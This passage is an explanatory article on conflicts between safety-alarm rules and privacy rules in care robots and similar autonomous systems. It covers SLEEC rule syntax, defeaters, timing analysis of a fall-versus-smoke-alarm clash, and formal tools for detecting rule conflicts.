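# When a Safety Alarm Rule and a Privacy Rule Conflict in an Autonomous System, and How to Resolve It

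## What are a safety alarm rule and a privacy rule?

Fall monitors, AI assistants and robots that help people at home work under rules about how they may treat the people around them. A safety alarm rule, or alarm rule for short, requires such a system to warn someone or call for help when it detects danger. A privacy rule forbids or limits watching, entering, recording or telling others. Both are normative requirements, meaning rules that limit how a system may act for social, legal, ethical or similar reasons, not rules about its task. Usually a system can obey both, but in some emergencies the privacy rule forbids the call for help that the alarm rule requires.

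The care robot of a research project called ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) is a good place to see this. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out several rules for it, including these two:

- R2: after a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within 2 minutes.
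- R3: after finding a person on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case it must not call for 4 minutes.

The project built its prototype for a person living at home with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona helped choose its two jobs, which are helping the user cook a simple pasta dish and calling for support after a fall or in a fire. The prototype uses a TIAGo, a wheeled robot made by PAL Robotics. According to the University of Toronto, the robot is 110 to 140 cm tall, has one arm that can lift 3 kg and a 3D camera on its head, and can speak and recognise speech. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) reports tests in simulation and with a real TIAGo in a home-like setting. Those tests concerned safe routes and meal preparation,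 and the fall in the project's demonstration video is simulated, so R2 and R3 are best read as a worked example.

### The parts of a rule

The formal version of R2 is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". This is a SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule, a normative requirement in the form "when trigger then response unless condition". The trigger is the event that makes the rule apply, here the smoke alarm, and the response is what the rule then requires or forbids, here a call to emergency support within two minutes. A call after three minutes breaks R2 even if the fire brigade still arrives in time. R2 has no "unless" condition, so it applies regardless of who is at home or what they have said.

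R3 begins in the same way: "when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes". It then goes on: "unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes". An "unless" clause of this sort is a defeater, a condition that cancels a rule's response or replaces it with another. Here it replaces a duty to call with a ban on calling. The same four minutes therefore mean different things in the two halves of the rule. In the first half they are a deadline, and one call at any point before it is enough. In the second they are a prohibition window, and one call at any point inside it is a violation. (In discussing the rule, Calinescu and colleagues at one point put the ban at three minutes; the rule as written has four.)

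R2 and R3 are written in a language from *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023). The language requires a time limit on every ban, because a ban without one would disable the action permanently. Once the four minutes are over, R3 on its own neither requires nor forbids a call. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses "obligation" both for an event that must occur within a time limit and for one that must not. It is easier to use "obligation" only for the duty to act and "prohibition" for the duty to refrain.

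The remaining part of R3, humanAssents, is a measure, which is a fact the system can check when it needs to. The robot receives an event, such as a smoke alarm, when it happens, but it has to query a measure. The query always returns a value, which may be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale such as light, moderate or strong wind. Some measures come straight from a sensor, while others are inferred, such as a user's distress estimated from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. ALMI relies on voice recognition for assent, and because humanAssents can only be true or false, a firm "no" and the silence of an unconscious person give the same value.

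Guardrails apply these rules while the robot is running. A guardrail is a component that checks the robot's planned actions against the rules and can block or change those actions.

### From a principle to a rule

People start with principles such as autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. These are too general for a machine to follow, so they have to be turned into expressions like "not humanAssents". *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this, using the example of a robot that helps a person to dress at home. It works through every step for one of the robot's rules, about opening the curtains.

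The work starts with stakeholders, who include users, carers, developers, lawyers, ethicists and anyone else with a say or an interest in the rules. They choose the principles that matter in the setting, drawing on moral philosophy, law, professional codes, and cultural and religious custom. For the dressing robot, these include doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and privacy. Townsend and colleagues leave the principles unranked because they expect each one's importance to vary with the context.

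Next, the stakeholders look for a proxy, which is something the system can observe that stands in for a value. A robot can't sense autonomy directly, but it can hear a person's instructions, and following them is one way to respect that person's autonomy. The stakeholders then match the proxy to what the robot can do. This robot has voice recognition and a link to the home's automatic curtains, so a preliminary rule can be that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

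The stakeholders now ask what could go wrong if the robot simply obeyed. The user may be undressed, and open curtains would expose them. Obeying would respect the user's autonomy but not their privacy, so somebody has to judge which matters more here. Townsend and colleagues side with privacy and add an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed if the user is undressed and explains why. But a user whose robot refuses a simple request may become highly distressed, which is a psychological harm. Under a further exception, the robot therefore opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. The refinement ends when more changes would add nothing useful.

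The finished rule reverses its instruction twice, and people decided on each reversal in advance. The robot only has to detect whether the user is dressed and how upset they are.

Calinescu and colleagues derive R3 in a similar way. They start from autonomy, take assent as its proxy, and map assent to a capability called humanAssents. The robot could originally detect a person on the floor and call for support, but it couldn't check for assent. The designers added that capability because of the ethical and legal frameworks they had consulted. Capabilities can also create the privacy problem. The camera that recognises a fall also films the user and any visitors, whereas an infrared motion sensor would reveal much less.

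The quality of these rules depends on the proxies they use and on who writes them. Townsend and colleagues accept that a set of privacy rules will capture only some features of privacy. Assent is a similarly limited proxy for autonomy, especially when the user has a cognitive impairment. The University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* lists four people who wrote SLEEC rules for the robot: a computer scientist, an engineer, a social and moral psychologist, and a specialist in moral psychology and law. This kind of rule-writing extends well beyond one robot. Feng and colleagues examined 233 rules in nine case studies and found 62 problems, including conflicts.

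*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) still follows the same loop, stopping only when the rules are free of conflict. Townsend and colleagues, though, thought that some deep moral conflicts might have no resolution, and that the best option in those cases was to find the conflicts and agree on a policy.

### What an alarm can harm

Privacy is only one of several interests that can weigh against an alarm, and a measure that protects one may not protect another. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, help to separate these interests. They recruited 23 people at a nursing home, including residents, caregivers, therapists and relatives, and asked them about a robot that would accompany residents to therapy.

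Information privacy is a person's control over what others learn about them. An emergency call discloses at least that something has happened and where, and it may disclose much more. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe a firefighting drone that reports a fire by sending its operators video of the building and any bystanders in view. In the nursing home, caregivers broadly agreed that conversations with the robot should stay confidential, but made an exception for information about a resident's physical and mental condition. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel that staff were watching them through the robot.

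Physical privacy concerns access to a person's body and rooms. One resident was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (Rueben, Grimm and colleagues, 2017) includes modesty in this category, along with personal space and territory. For someone who has fallen in the bathroom, modesty may matter more than any worry about data.

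Freedom to refuse help is a separate matter because it concerns who decides. When Zhong and Schmiedel asked what the robot should do if a resident declined therapy, every group wanted the robot to accept the refusal in the end, though all except the residents wanted it to try some persuasion first. Refusal and privacy can overlap, because overriding a person's decision can also take away their control over whose company they keep, which Zhong and Schmiedel count as social privacy.

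R3 is a borderline case. It protects privacy because, if the robot makes no call, no stranger comes on the phone or to the door. But it bans the call only when the user has not assented, and Calinescu and colleagues give respect for autonomy as its purpose. R3 therefore also protects the user's refusal. A user might not mind who hears about the fall and still not want an ambulance.

Such reluctance is common. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Many had call alarms, yet in most of these long waits nobody used one. Participants and carers mentioned worries about independence, a sense that alarms were irrelevant to them, and practical difficulties. Only some of this is refusal in R3's sense, and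 people with severe cognitive impairment were much more likely to be left lying for a long time. Long waits can lead to pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia, pneumonia and sometimes death. The study supports having a rule that takes account of refusals, but it also shows how much harm such a rule can do if the robot mistakes helplessness for refusal.

Comfort is the remaining interest. The firefighting drone sounds a loud alarm when its battery runs low, so its designers had to consider the people standing next to it. In the nursing home, all groups valued calmness, and one caregiver wanted the robot to respond slowly because frantic reactions would overwhelm residents.

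These differences matter when designers try to make an alarm less intrusive. A voice-only call avoids showing an undressed user, but it still overrides a refusal. A silent alert keeps the room calm but shares at least as much information as a siren.

### Tension and conflict

Safety is nearly always in tension with each of these interests. This is a tension between values, and good design can often manage it. Townsend and colleagues' dressing robot can call its support team by voice, and one of their draft rules allows a video call for a distressed user only if they are fully dressed. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which medical staff and caregivers disagreed about using cameras to detect falls in the bathroom. The study's researchers responded with software that analyses the movement of a person's joints instead of storing the pictures.

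*From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, late 2026) describes a robot dog that manages the tension between the two rules by asking "Are you okay?" when it detects signs of a fall or collapse. The user can prevent an alarm by saying "okay" or pressing a button. Otherwise the robot raises the alarm after 60 seconds, or after 40 or 20 if further signs of trouble appear. It processes video and sound locally and stores neither. Silence leads this robot to call for help, whereas under R3 as written, silence counts as a lack of assent and blocks the call. The system kept to its timings in 105 automated trials and 25 staged ones, but a single researcher played the user in all the staged trials, so they provide little evidence of how frightened or confused older people would respond.

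A conflict is a narrower and harder problem, which Townsend and colleagues, following the philosopher John Horty, define as a situation in which a system ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. Suppose that the ALMI user has fallen and refuses a call, and that the smoke alarm goes off shortly afterwards. R2 now requires a call and R3 forbids one. A gentler question or a more discreet camera would not help, because whatever the robot does will break one of its rules. Each rule is sensible on its own, and on most days the robot can obey both. Engineers call this a situational conflict because it arises only in some circumstances, and here a few minutes' difference in timing can decide whether it does.

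## When can the two rules not both be satisfied?

Whether R2 and R3 conflict depends on how much time passes between the fall and the smoke alarm. If the alarm goes off an hour after the fall, the ban on calling has expired and the robot can call. If it goes off one minute after the fall, no call at any time will satisfy both rules. The boundary between these cases is easy to work out for two rules, and engineers have built tools that automatically search larger rule sets for conflicts.

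### The collision in minutes

Start the clock when the robot finds the user on the floor, and suppose that the user does not assent to a call. R3 then forbids a call from minute 0 to minute P, where P is the length of the prohibition window. If the smoke alarm goes off g minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call between minute g and minute g + D, where D is the deadline. The robot can obey both rules only if some part of R2's window lies outside R3's. When the fall comes first, no such part exists if g + D is at most P, or in other words if

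0 ≤ g ≤ P − D.

In Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules, P is 4 and D is 2, so the rules conflict if the alarm goes off between 0 and 2 minutes after the fall.

| Smoke alarm | R2 requires a call | Time in which a call satisfies both rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute before the fall | between minutes −1 and 1 | the minute before the fall |
| at the moment of the fall | between minutes 0 and 2 | none |
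| 1 minute after | between minutes 1 and 3 | none |
| 2 minutes after | between minutes 2 and 4 | none |
| 3 minutes after | between minutes 3 and 5 | after minute 4, up to minute 5 |
| 5 minutes after | between minutes 5 and 7 | the full two minutes |

The case of exactly two minutes counts as a conflict because Feng and colleagues' formal definitions include both ends of a window. A call at exactly minute 4 would meet R2's deadline but break R3.

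With a three-minute ban (P = 3), the formula gives a conflict only if the smoke alarm goes off in the first minute after the fall, though R3 forbids an immediate call for all three minutes. Calinescu and colleagues use this ban in discussing the rule, but they describe a conflict whenever the alarm goes off within three minutes of the fall.

Even when the robot can obey both rules, it may have to delay its call. If the smoke alarm goes off three minutes after the fall, the robot can obey both only by waiting a minute while the alarm sounds. Any alarm between minutes 2 and 4 requires such a delay, which is almost two minutes in the worst case. A check that looks only for conflicts will miss this delay, although it could matter a great deal in a fire.

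The result also depends on the time limits. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) uses the same clash between a smoke alarm and a refused call as an example, but gives the robot 300 seconds to call after the alarm. If the fall came first, this five-minute deadline would always leave at least a minute for the call after R3's four-minute ban ended. Because changing the timing can remove the conflict without changing the values behind the rules, one possible repair is to shorten the ban.

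The robot cannot avoid the conflict if the fall comes first, but it can if the smoke alarm does. Suppose the alarm goes off and the user falls a minute later, before the robot has called. The robot has one minute left to call under R2, but R3 forbids a call for the next four minutes, so it can no longer satisfy both rules. It could have avoided this conflict by calling as soon as it heard the alarm.

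R3 depends on whether the user assents at the time of the fall, even if they later change their mind, because the robot reads the measures in a defeater when the trigger occurs. For example, if a user refused a call at minute 0, then smelled smoke at minute 1 and asked for the fire brigade, R3 as written would still forbid the call until minute 4.

Repeated detections can keep a call banned past its deadline, because every occurrence of a trigger opens a new window under Feng and colleagues' definitions. Suppose the smoke alarm goes off at minute 3 and the robot waits for the ban to end at minute 4. If it detects the person on the floor again at minute 3.5, still without assent, a second ban runs to minute 7.5, and the robot has no permitted time to call before the deadline at minute 5.

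It is unknown how often a fall and a smoke alarm happen this close together, but the two events are not independent. A person may fall while hurrying away from smoke. ALMI's user may also fall while cooking and leave a pan on the heat, though the pan could easily take more than two minutes to set off an alarm.

### Vacuous and situational conflicts

Besides situational conflicts, Feng and colleagues define vacuous conflicts, in which a rule can never apply without the system breaking some rule.

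In their example of a vacuous conflict, a dressing robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed, but a second rule forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request. Both periods start at the same request, so g is always 0, and P − D is 10. The robot must therefore break a rule whenever a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened. R2 avoids this problem because, on a day without a fall, the robot can answer a smoke alarm with a call without breaking any rule.

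A rule has a situational conflict if there is a situation in which the system has broken no rule so far, but every possible continuation breaks one. A situation consists mainly of a history, meaning every event and every value of the measures up to the moment when the rule applies. It can also fix some later values of the measures, for instance that the user goes on refusing, but it can't fix any later events, because the aim is to show that nothing the system does from then on can prevent a violation. A vacuous conflict is one that arises in every situation where the rule applies.

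This definition is hard to check by computer because a program would have to find a history and then show that all of its continuations fail, and there may be infinitely many. Feng and colleagues use a shortcut, which works because every time limit in the SLEEC language is an unbroken stretch of time. They look for a required window that forbidden windows cover completely. If a response must happen by a deadline, and a ban on that response is already running and lasts at least until the deadline, they call the response blocked. In the example, R3 blocks the call when g + D is at most P, so the general test gives the same inequality as before.

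A rule may also include a fallback, introduced by the word "otherwise". The firefighting drone of Getir Yaman and colleagues must sound an alarm within two seconds if it starts filming near a person. If it doesn't sound the alarm in time, it must fly home. A rule like this is in conflict only if other rules forbid both the first response and the fallback.

The definition does not distinguish conflicts that the system could have avoided from those that it could not. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the dressing robot has to open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support. Ten minutes after the call, a second event triggers a 30-minute ban on opening them. The ban covers all of the remaining time, so the rules conflict, but the robot could have opened the curtains before the ban began. The distinction is useful to a designer because acting promptly would remove this conflict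 but would not help a user who refuses a call and then hears a smoke alarm.

### Checking rules in pairs

Getir Yaman and colleagues check rules two at a time to see whether a system could reach a point where it cannot satisfy both. Their tool translates each SLEEC rule into tock-CSP, a version of communicating sequential processes (a mathematical notation for interacting systems) in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. Each rule becomes a process that allows some events and refuses others. For example, the process for R3 refuses a call for four minutes after a fall if the user does not assent.

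The method runs the two processes in parallel, so an event they share can happen only if both allow it. The model checker FDR then explores every state the combination can reach. A conflict appears as a state where nothing can happen except possibly the passing of time.

For R2 and R3, with one tock per minute, FDR would reach such a state through the following steps:

1. The robot finds the user on the floor, and the user does not assent.
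2. One tock passes and the smoke alarm goes off.
3. Two more tocks pass without a call.

R2 now requires an immediate call, and R3 does not allow it. FDR outputs such a sequence, called a counterexample, which shows one way to reach the conflict.

Only pairs of rules that share an event need checking. The version of ALMI that Feng and colleagues analysed had 39 rules, which make 741 pairs, but many of these pairs share no event. For example, a rule about reminding the user of meal times has no event in common with R2, so neither can stop the robot from obeying the other.

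The method's weakness is that it ignores all other rules. Suppose R2 required a robot that could not call the emergency services to message a relative instead, and an additional rule forbade messages to relatives after the user had asked for privacy. With only R2 and R3, the robot could send the message. With only R2 and the additional rule, it could call promptly. With all three it could do neither, and comparing two rules at a time would not reveal this. The method can also report a conflict that never occurs, because two rules may conflict only after events that another rule would have prevented.

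An extra process stores the value of each measure when a rule first reads it, and supplies that value whenever a rule needs it again. This prevents false conflicts in which one rule assumes that the user assents and the other assumes that the user does not. It may also hide a real conflict that depends on the user changing their mind between two readings.

### Checking the whole rule set

Feng and colleagues' own method, N-Check, checks all the rules together. It translates them into logical formulas about events and when they happen. R2, for instance, becomes roughly "for every smoke alarm, there is a call no more than two minutes later". A satisfiability checker called LEGOS then searches for a set of events, times and measures that makes all the formulas true.

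To find a vacuous conflict, N-Check adds to the rules a statement that a particular rule applies, and LEGOS searches for any behaviour that satisfies the whole set. If there is none, that rule can never apply without a breach. To find a situational conflict, LEGOS searches for a history in which the rule applies, the system has broken no rules so far, and other rules block the required response.

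The tool that carries this out, LEGOS-SLEEC, prints the history it has found, with times and measures, lists the rules involved, and highlights the clauses responsible. It finds those clauses by running a second check, which proves that no behaviour can follow this history and obey every rule, and then tracing which parts of the rules the proof used.

Feng and colleagues prove that every situational conflict found in this way is a real one under their definitions. The reverse does not hold, and N-Check can miss what they call transitive conflicts. In these, no ban blocks the response when the rule first applies, but the system's other duties will force it to trigger one. Their example uses four abstract rules, which can be adapted to a home:

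- After a smoke alarm, the robot must call for help within 5 minutes.
- After a smoke alarm, the robot must not speak to the user for 1 minute.
- After a fall, the robot must speak to the user within 3 minutes.
- After speaking to the user, the robot must not call for help for 4 minutes.

Suppose that the robot has just spoken to the user when a fall and a smoke alarm happen together. The existing ban on calling ends just before minute 4, which would leave about a minute to call before the deadline at minute 5. But the robot must speak to the user again after minute 1 and no later than minute 3, and doing so starts a new four-minute ban before the old one ends. The new ban lasts beyond minute 5, so the robot can't make a permitted call in time, even though no ban covered the whole window at the moment of the alarm. To catch this, a checker would have to consider every time the robot might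 speak, a problem that Feng and colleagues left for later work.

The same rule can also have different meanings in the two methods. One rule requires the drone to go home but sets no time limit. Under Getir Yaman and colleagues' method, the drone may do this at any later time. Under Feng and colleagues' method, a missing limit means zero, so the drone must leave at once. A team that uses both tools can avoid this mismatch by writing out every time limit.

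Neither method can find a conflict that depends on a fact the rules don't state. A duty to "CallEmergencySupport" and a ban on "ShareLocation" have no event in common, so both tools would treat them as unrelated unless somebody added a rule stating that a call gives away the user's address. This limitation is especially serious for privacy rules because almost any alarm discloses something. Researchers have begun to use large language models to identify such relationships between a system's capabilities so that the formal checks can account for them.

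Calinescu and colleagues recommend using both methods, partly because the logical check also tests for problems other than conflicts, such as how R3 treats an unresponsive user.

### What the 2024 evaluation found

Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine systems. A team of two to five people, with at least one technical and one non-technical member, wrote the rules for each system. The writers included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They reviewed the rules by hand before anyone ran the tool.

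| System | Rules | Defeaters | Situational conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, the care robot | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| ASPEN, which protects forests from pests and disease | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| AutoCar, which makes self-driving cars give priority to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| BSN, a network of health sensors worn on the body | 29 | 4 | 0 |
| DressAssist, the dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 1 |
| CSI-Cobot, for factory robots that work beside people | 20 | 8 | 0 |
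| DAISY, which directs patients in an emergency department | 26 | 20 | 1 |
| DPA, which checks data processing agreements against privacy law | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| SafeSCAD, which monitors whether a driver is paying attention | 28 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 233 | 111 | 20 |

N-Check found 20 situational conflicts, each involving two or three rules, and no vacuous conflicts. The rule writers examined all 20 and dismissed none as spurious. Analysing a whole rule set took less than a minute on a laptop.

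The conflicts arose only in narrow circumstances. The tool typically listed 20 to 33 measures for a conflict, and only two or three had to take particular values for it to arise. This helps explain why careful people had missed these conflicts when they read the rules. The manual review probably removed any vacuous conflicts, which are much easier to notice because they arise every time a rule applies.

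The number of conflicts has little to do with the number of rules. ALMI had the most rules and ASPEN the fewest, but both had three conflicts. Exceptions, or defeaters, may prevent conflicts, but nine rule sets are too few to tell. SafeSCAD had three defeaters and eight conflicts, while DressAssist had 39 defeaters and one conflict. However, the body sensor network had no conflicts with only four defeaters.

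There are two reasons to be cautious about the total. First, the rule writers and the method's developers were co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept the two groups apart throughout the project, but the rule writers who judged the results still had an interest in the tool's success. Second, several systems were well advanced, and their designers had already resolved many problems. Together with the manual review, this probably lowered the count, so a first draft of a rule set may well contain more conflicts than these did.

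The evaluation also could not measure how many conflicts N-Check missed, since nobody had a complete list to compare against. Feng and colleagues did not compare its results numerically with those of the pairwise method, because the two methods define problems differently. The evidence is better for vacuous conflicts, because AutoCheck, an older tool that looks for exactly that kind, confirmed that there were none.

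### Making the results readable

Lawyers, ethicists and carers have to decide what to do about a conflict, so they need to understand the tool's output. The first version of LEGOS-SLEEC printed too much. It listed the value of every measure at every moment in the history, including values unrelated to the conflict.

Kolyakov and colleagues' version prints only the measures that appear in the triggers and defeaters of the conflicting rules. For a conflict in the ALMI rules, the old output listed 15 values, of which people needed three, and the new output listed only those three. The researchers tested the change with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each used the old version on one rule set and the new version on another, and all four understood and resolved a conflict faster with the new version.

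Only four people took part, and the differences between them were large. The doctor, using the old version, dealt with the ALMI conflict faster than either person who used the new version on it. The new version also autocompletes rules as the user types, which accounts for some of the time saved.

FDR's counterexamples are even harder for a newcomer to understand. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example in which one rule requires a call within two minutes of any fall, and another forbids a call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. FDR reports the clash as a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a string of tocks, with no explanation of what went wrong. By Feng and colleagues' definition, the rule that forbids the call has a vacuous conflict, because it can never apply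 without a rule being broken.

Kleijwegt and colleagues built SLEEC-LLM, which passes the counterexample to a large language model along with the rules, their formal version and a description of the system. The model returns a scenario in plain language, the type of error and two suggested changes. FDR still detects the conflicts, so a mistake by the language model can mislead people about a conflict but can't create one.

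Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool on rule sets in which the researchers had planted faults. With the language model, both groups fixed all four problems, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25 minutes allowed. Without it, each group fixed only two problems in the other rule set before time ran out. The participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with the rules' syntax. Both groups used the language model first, so tiredness could account for part of the gap.

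### A patient's request for privacy

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of conflict in the body sensor network, which monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. Suppose a patient asks it to stop monitoring while it rates the patient's health risk as high. An alarm rule then requires the system to notify a caregiver. If the patient also asks for privacy and does not consent to involving anyone else, a privacy rule forbids that notification. Silva Junior and colleagues call this a trade-off between avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy and privacy.

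This conflict depends less on chance than the one between R2 and R3, which requires a fall and a smoke alarm within two minutes of each other. Here the same person makes both requests and may well make them together, since a patient who wants the monitoring to stop is quite likely to want privacy too. So g in the earlier formula will often be 0, and the rules will then conflict whenever the ban on notifying the caregiver lasts at least as long as the time allowed for notifying them.

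Silva Junior and colleagues give this case as an illustration. When they ran LEGOS-SLEEC on their full set of rules, it reported a different conflict, between consent and outdoor patient tracking. One rule requires the system to continue outdoor tracking within 300 seconds of starting it. Another forbids outdoor tracking once the patient has switched to partial monitoring. If the patient changes their consent during tracking, the system can't obey both. There was also a physical obstacle, because switching off the sensors would have compromised the whole system. Two requirements engineers and the system's own engineer discussed how to change the rules, but no patient or caregiver took part.

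In the 2024 evaluation, this network's 29 rules produced no situational conflicts. The 2026 rules came from a broader model, which included the system's ordinary tasks and its adjustments to changes in consent as well as its ethical requirements. For every task that an event could interrupt, the translation produced a duty to carry out the task and a ban that applied after the interruption. Silva Junior and colleagues found that unresolved interruptions of this kind were a major source of conflicts. A finding of no conflicts therefore applies only to the rules that were checked, and designers need to repeat the check whenever they add a rule or give the system a new task.

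## What does a defeater do?

R3's defeater turns a duty to call for help into a ban on calling. Philosophers studied defeaters long before engineers wrote them into robots, and their work helps explain why some "unless" clauses go wrong.

### Two ways to defeat a reason

A defeater is further information that makes a good reason for a conclusion no longer good enough. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987) describes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the conclusion, without favouring the opposite. In one of Pollock's examples, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that red lights are shining on it undercuts that reason but does not show the object is some other colour, since red things also look red under red light.

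Either kind of defeater can apply to an alarm. Suppose a care robot finds its user on the floor, which is a reason to call for help. If the user refuses help, the refusal is a rebutting defeater because it gives the robot a reason not to call, though it casts no doubt on the fall. Now suppose the smoke detector goes off, but the robot knows the detector is faulty. The fault undercuts the alarm as evidence of a fire without being evidence that there is no fire. If the robot's camera shows smoke, the robot still has a good reason to call.

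The two defeaters need different handling. Someone has to weigh a refusal against the danger, and a grave enough danger may outweigh it. If a detector beeps at random, there is nothing to weigh, and the robot should look for better evidence.

John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) gives a more formal account. A default rule has a premise and a conclusion, and it means that the premise is normally a good reason for the conclusion. The facts trigger a default when they make its premise true. If the facts trigger two defaults whose conclusions contradict each other, the stronger one defeats the weaker. The robot's situation needs three defaults, listed here from weakest to strongest:

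- If the user is on the floor, call for help.
- If the user refuses help, do not call.
- If the smoke alarm goes off, call for help.

The robot should call when it knows only about the fall, should not call once it learns of the refusal, and should call after all if the smoke alarm then goes off. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can remove a conclusion that the old facts supported. The smoke default is the strongest of the three, but it has no effect unless the alarm goes off, because only a triggered default can defeat another.

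Horty treats undercutting as exclusion. A report that the detector is faulty removes the smoke default from consideration, however highly it ranks. If two triggered defaults conflict and neither is stronger, the theory allows either conclusion, so the robot needs another way to choose. It is a separate problem to determine where the ranking comes from.

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) use this idea of a stronger triggered default to write rules for a care robot that gives out medicines. If the user refuses a medicine that is not critical, the robot does not give it, unless the user has refused it a set number of times, in which case the robot reports the refusals to a human supervisor. The defeater here makes the robot disclose refusals it would otherwise keep private. The same rule could take the form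 "if A and not C, then B", but the lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists the researchers consulted preferred "when A then B unless C", which is also easier to read when a rule has several defeaters.

### "Unless" in a SLEEC rule

A SLEEC rule can have any number of "unless" clauses, each with a condition and, optionally, its own response. The condition can refer only to measures, not to events. The smoke alarm in R2 is an event, so designers who wanted R3's ban to depend on smoke would have to add a measure for it.

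In the formal semantics of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the robot reads the measures when the trigger occurs, then tests the clauses from last to first and follows the first true one. If none is true, the original response applies. A later clause therefore overrides an earlier one when both are true.

A clause with no response cancels the rule, so the robot has no duty under that rule but may still act. Feng and colleagues give a short version of the curtain rule, in which a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. A robot that opened them while the user was underdressed would not break this rule, because the exception only lifts the duty to open them. To protect the user's privacy, the designers would have to forbid opening the curtains, either in a response to the exception or in a separate rule.

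An "unless" clause with its own response replaces the rule's original response. In an example from *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), a system that meets a patient must examine them within five minutes, unless the patient is stressed, in which case it must not examine them for two minutes. Only stress at the moment of meeting counts, so if the patient becomes stressed a minute later, the system must still examine them. If the patient is stressed at first and then calms down, the ban ends after two minutes, but the rule no longer requires an examination. A designer who meant to postpone the examination would have to write that into the rule.

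Replacement can also weaken a rule by accident. One of Kleijwegt and colleagues' rules requires a call for help within two minutes of a fall. If the emergency level is above L4, it instead requires a call with no time limit. They presumably meant an immediate call, but their tool uses Getir Yaman and colleagues' semantics, in which a response without a limit may come at any time, so the most serious falls would be the only ones without a deadline.

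### Two rules with two exceptions

The best-known example is the curtain rule from Townsend and colleagues' 2022 work. The robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but if an undressed user is highly distressed, it opens them anyway.

The system opens the curtains for a dressed user, whether calm or highly distressed. If the user is undressed and calm, it refuses and explains why. If the user is undressed and highly distressed, it opens the curtains, because the later exception overrides the earlier one. The rule therefore protects privacy in only one of the four combinations of dress and distress.

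Rule 4 for the firefighting drone is similar, but its last exception cancels the response. When the camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, or go home instead if a person is nearby. The last exception applies when the temperature is above 35°C.

| Person nearby? | Temperature | What Rule 4 requires when the camera starts |
|---|---|---|
| No | 35°C or below | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | 35°C or below | Go home |
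| No | Above 35°C | Nothing |
| Yes | Above 35°C | Nothing |

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain both exceptions. A loud alarm is antisocial when somebody is close by, and that person is probably a firefighter. A high temperature suggests a fire nearby, which matters more than any concern about filming a bystander, so the drone may use its camera freely.

Temperature is an imperfect proxy for fire, however. The air can pass 35°C on a summer afternoon, and bystanders then lose their privacy protection even though nothing is burning. A drone filming a real fire from a cooler spot would have to return home as soon as it detected a person, even one it was sent to help.

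### The dispute over the logic of "unless"

Suppose a rule says that a robot calls for help unless the user refuses. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) argue that this means only that the robot calls if the user does not refuse. Many readers will also take it to mean that the robot does not call if the user refuses, but the paper excludes this from the rule's meaning.

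Troquard and colleagues give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A listener will probably assume that Ana misses the meeting if she is in Rome. But the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may still attend remotely. Under a test from the philosopher Paul Grice, a suggestion that a speaker can withdraw without contradiction is not part of what the sentence means. They therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which is logically the same as "A or B", where both may be true.

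On the stricter reading, a refusal forbids the call, while on Quine's reading it only removes the duty to call, so the robot may still call for another reason, such as smoke. SLEEC's cancelling clauses follow Quine's reading. R3 is unambiguous because it states the ban explicitly.

A further disagreement arises when a rule has more than one exception. Troquard and colleagues nest the exceptions, so that a later one counts only if all the earlier ones are true as well. Take a rule with trigger T, exceptions C1 and C2, and responses O0, O1 and O2. The nested reading gives:

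- if T and not C1, then O0
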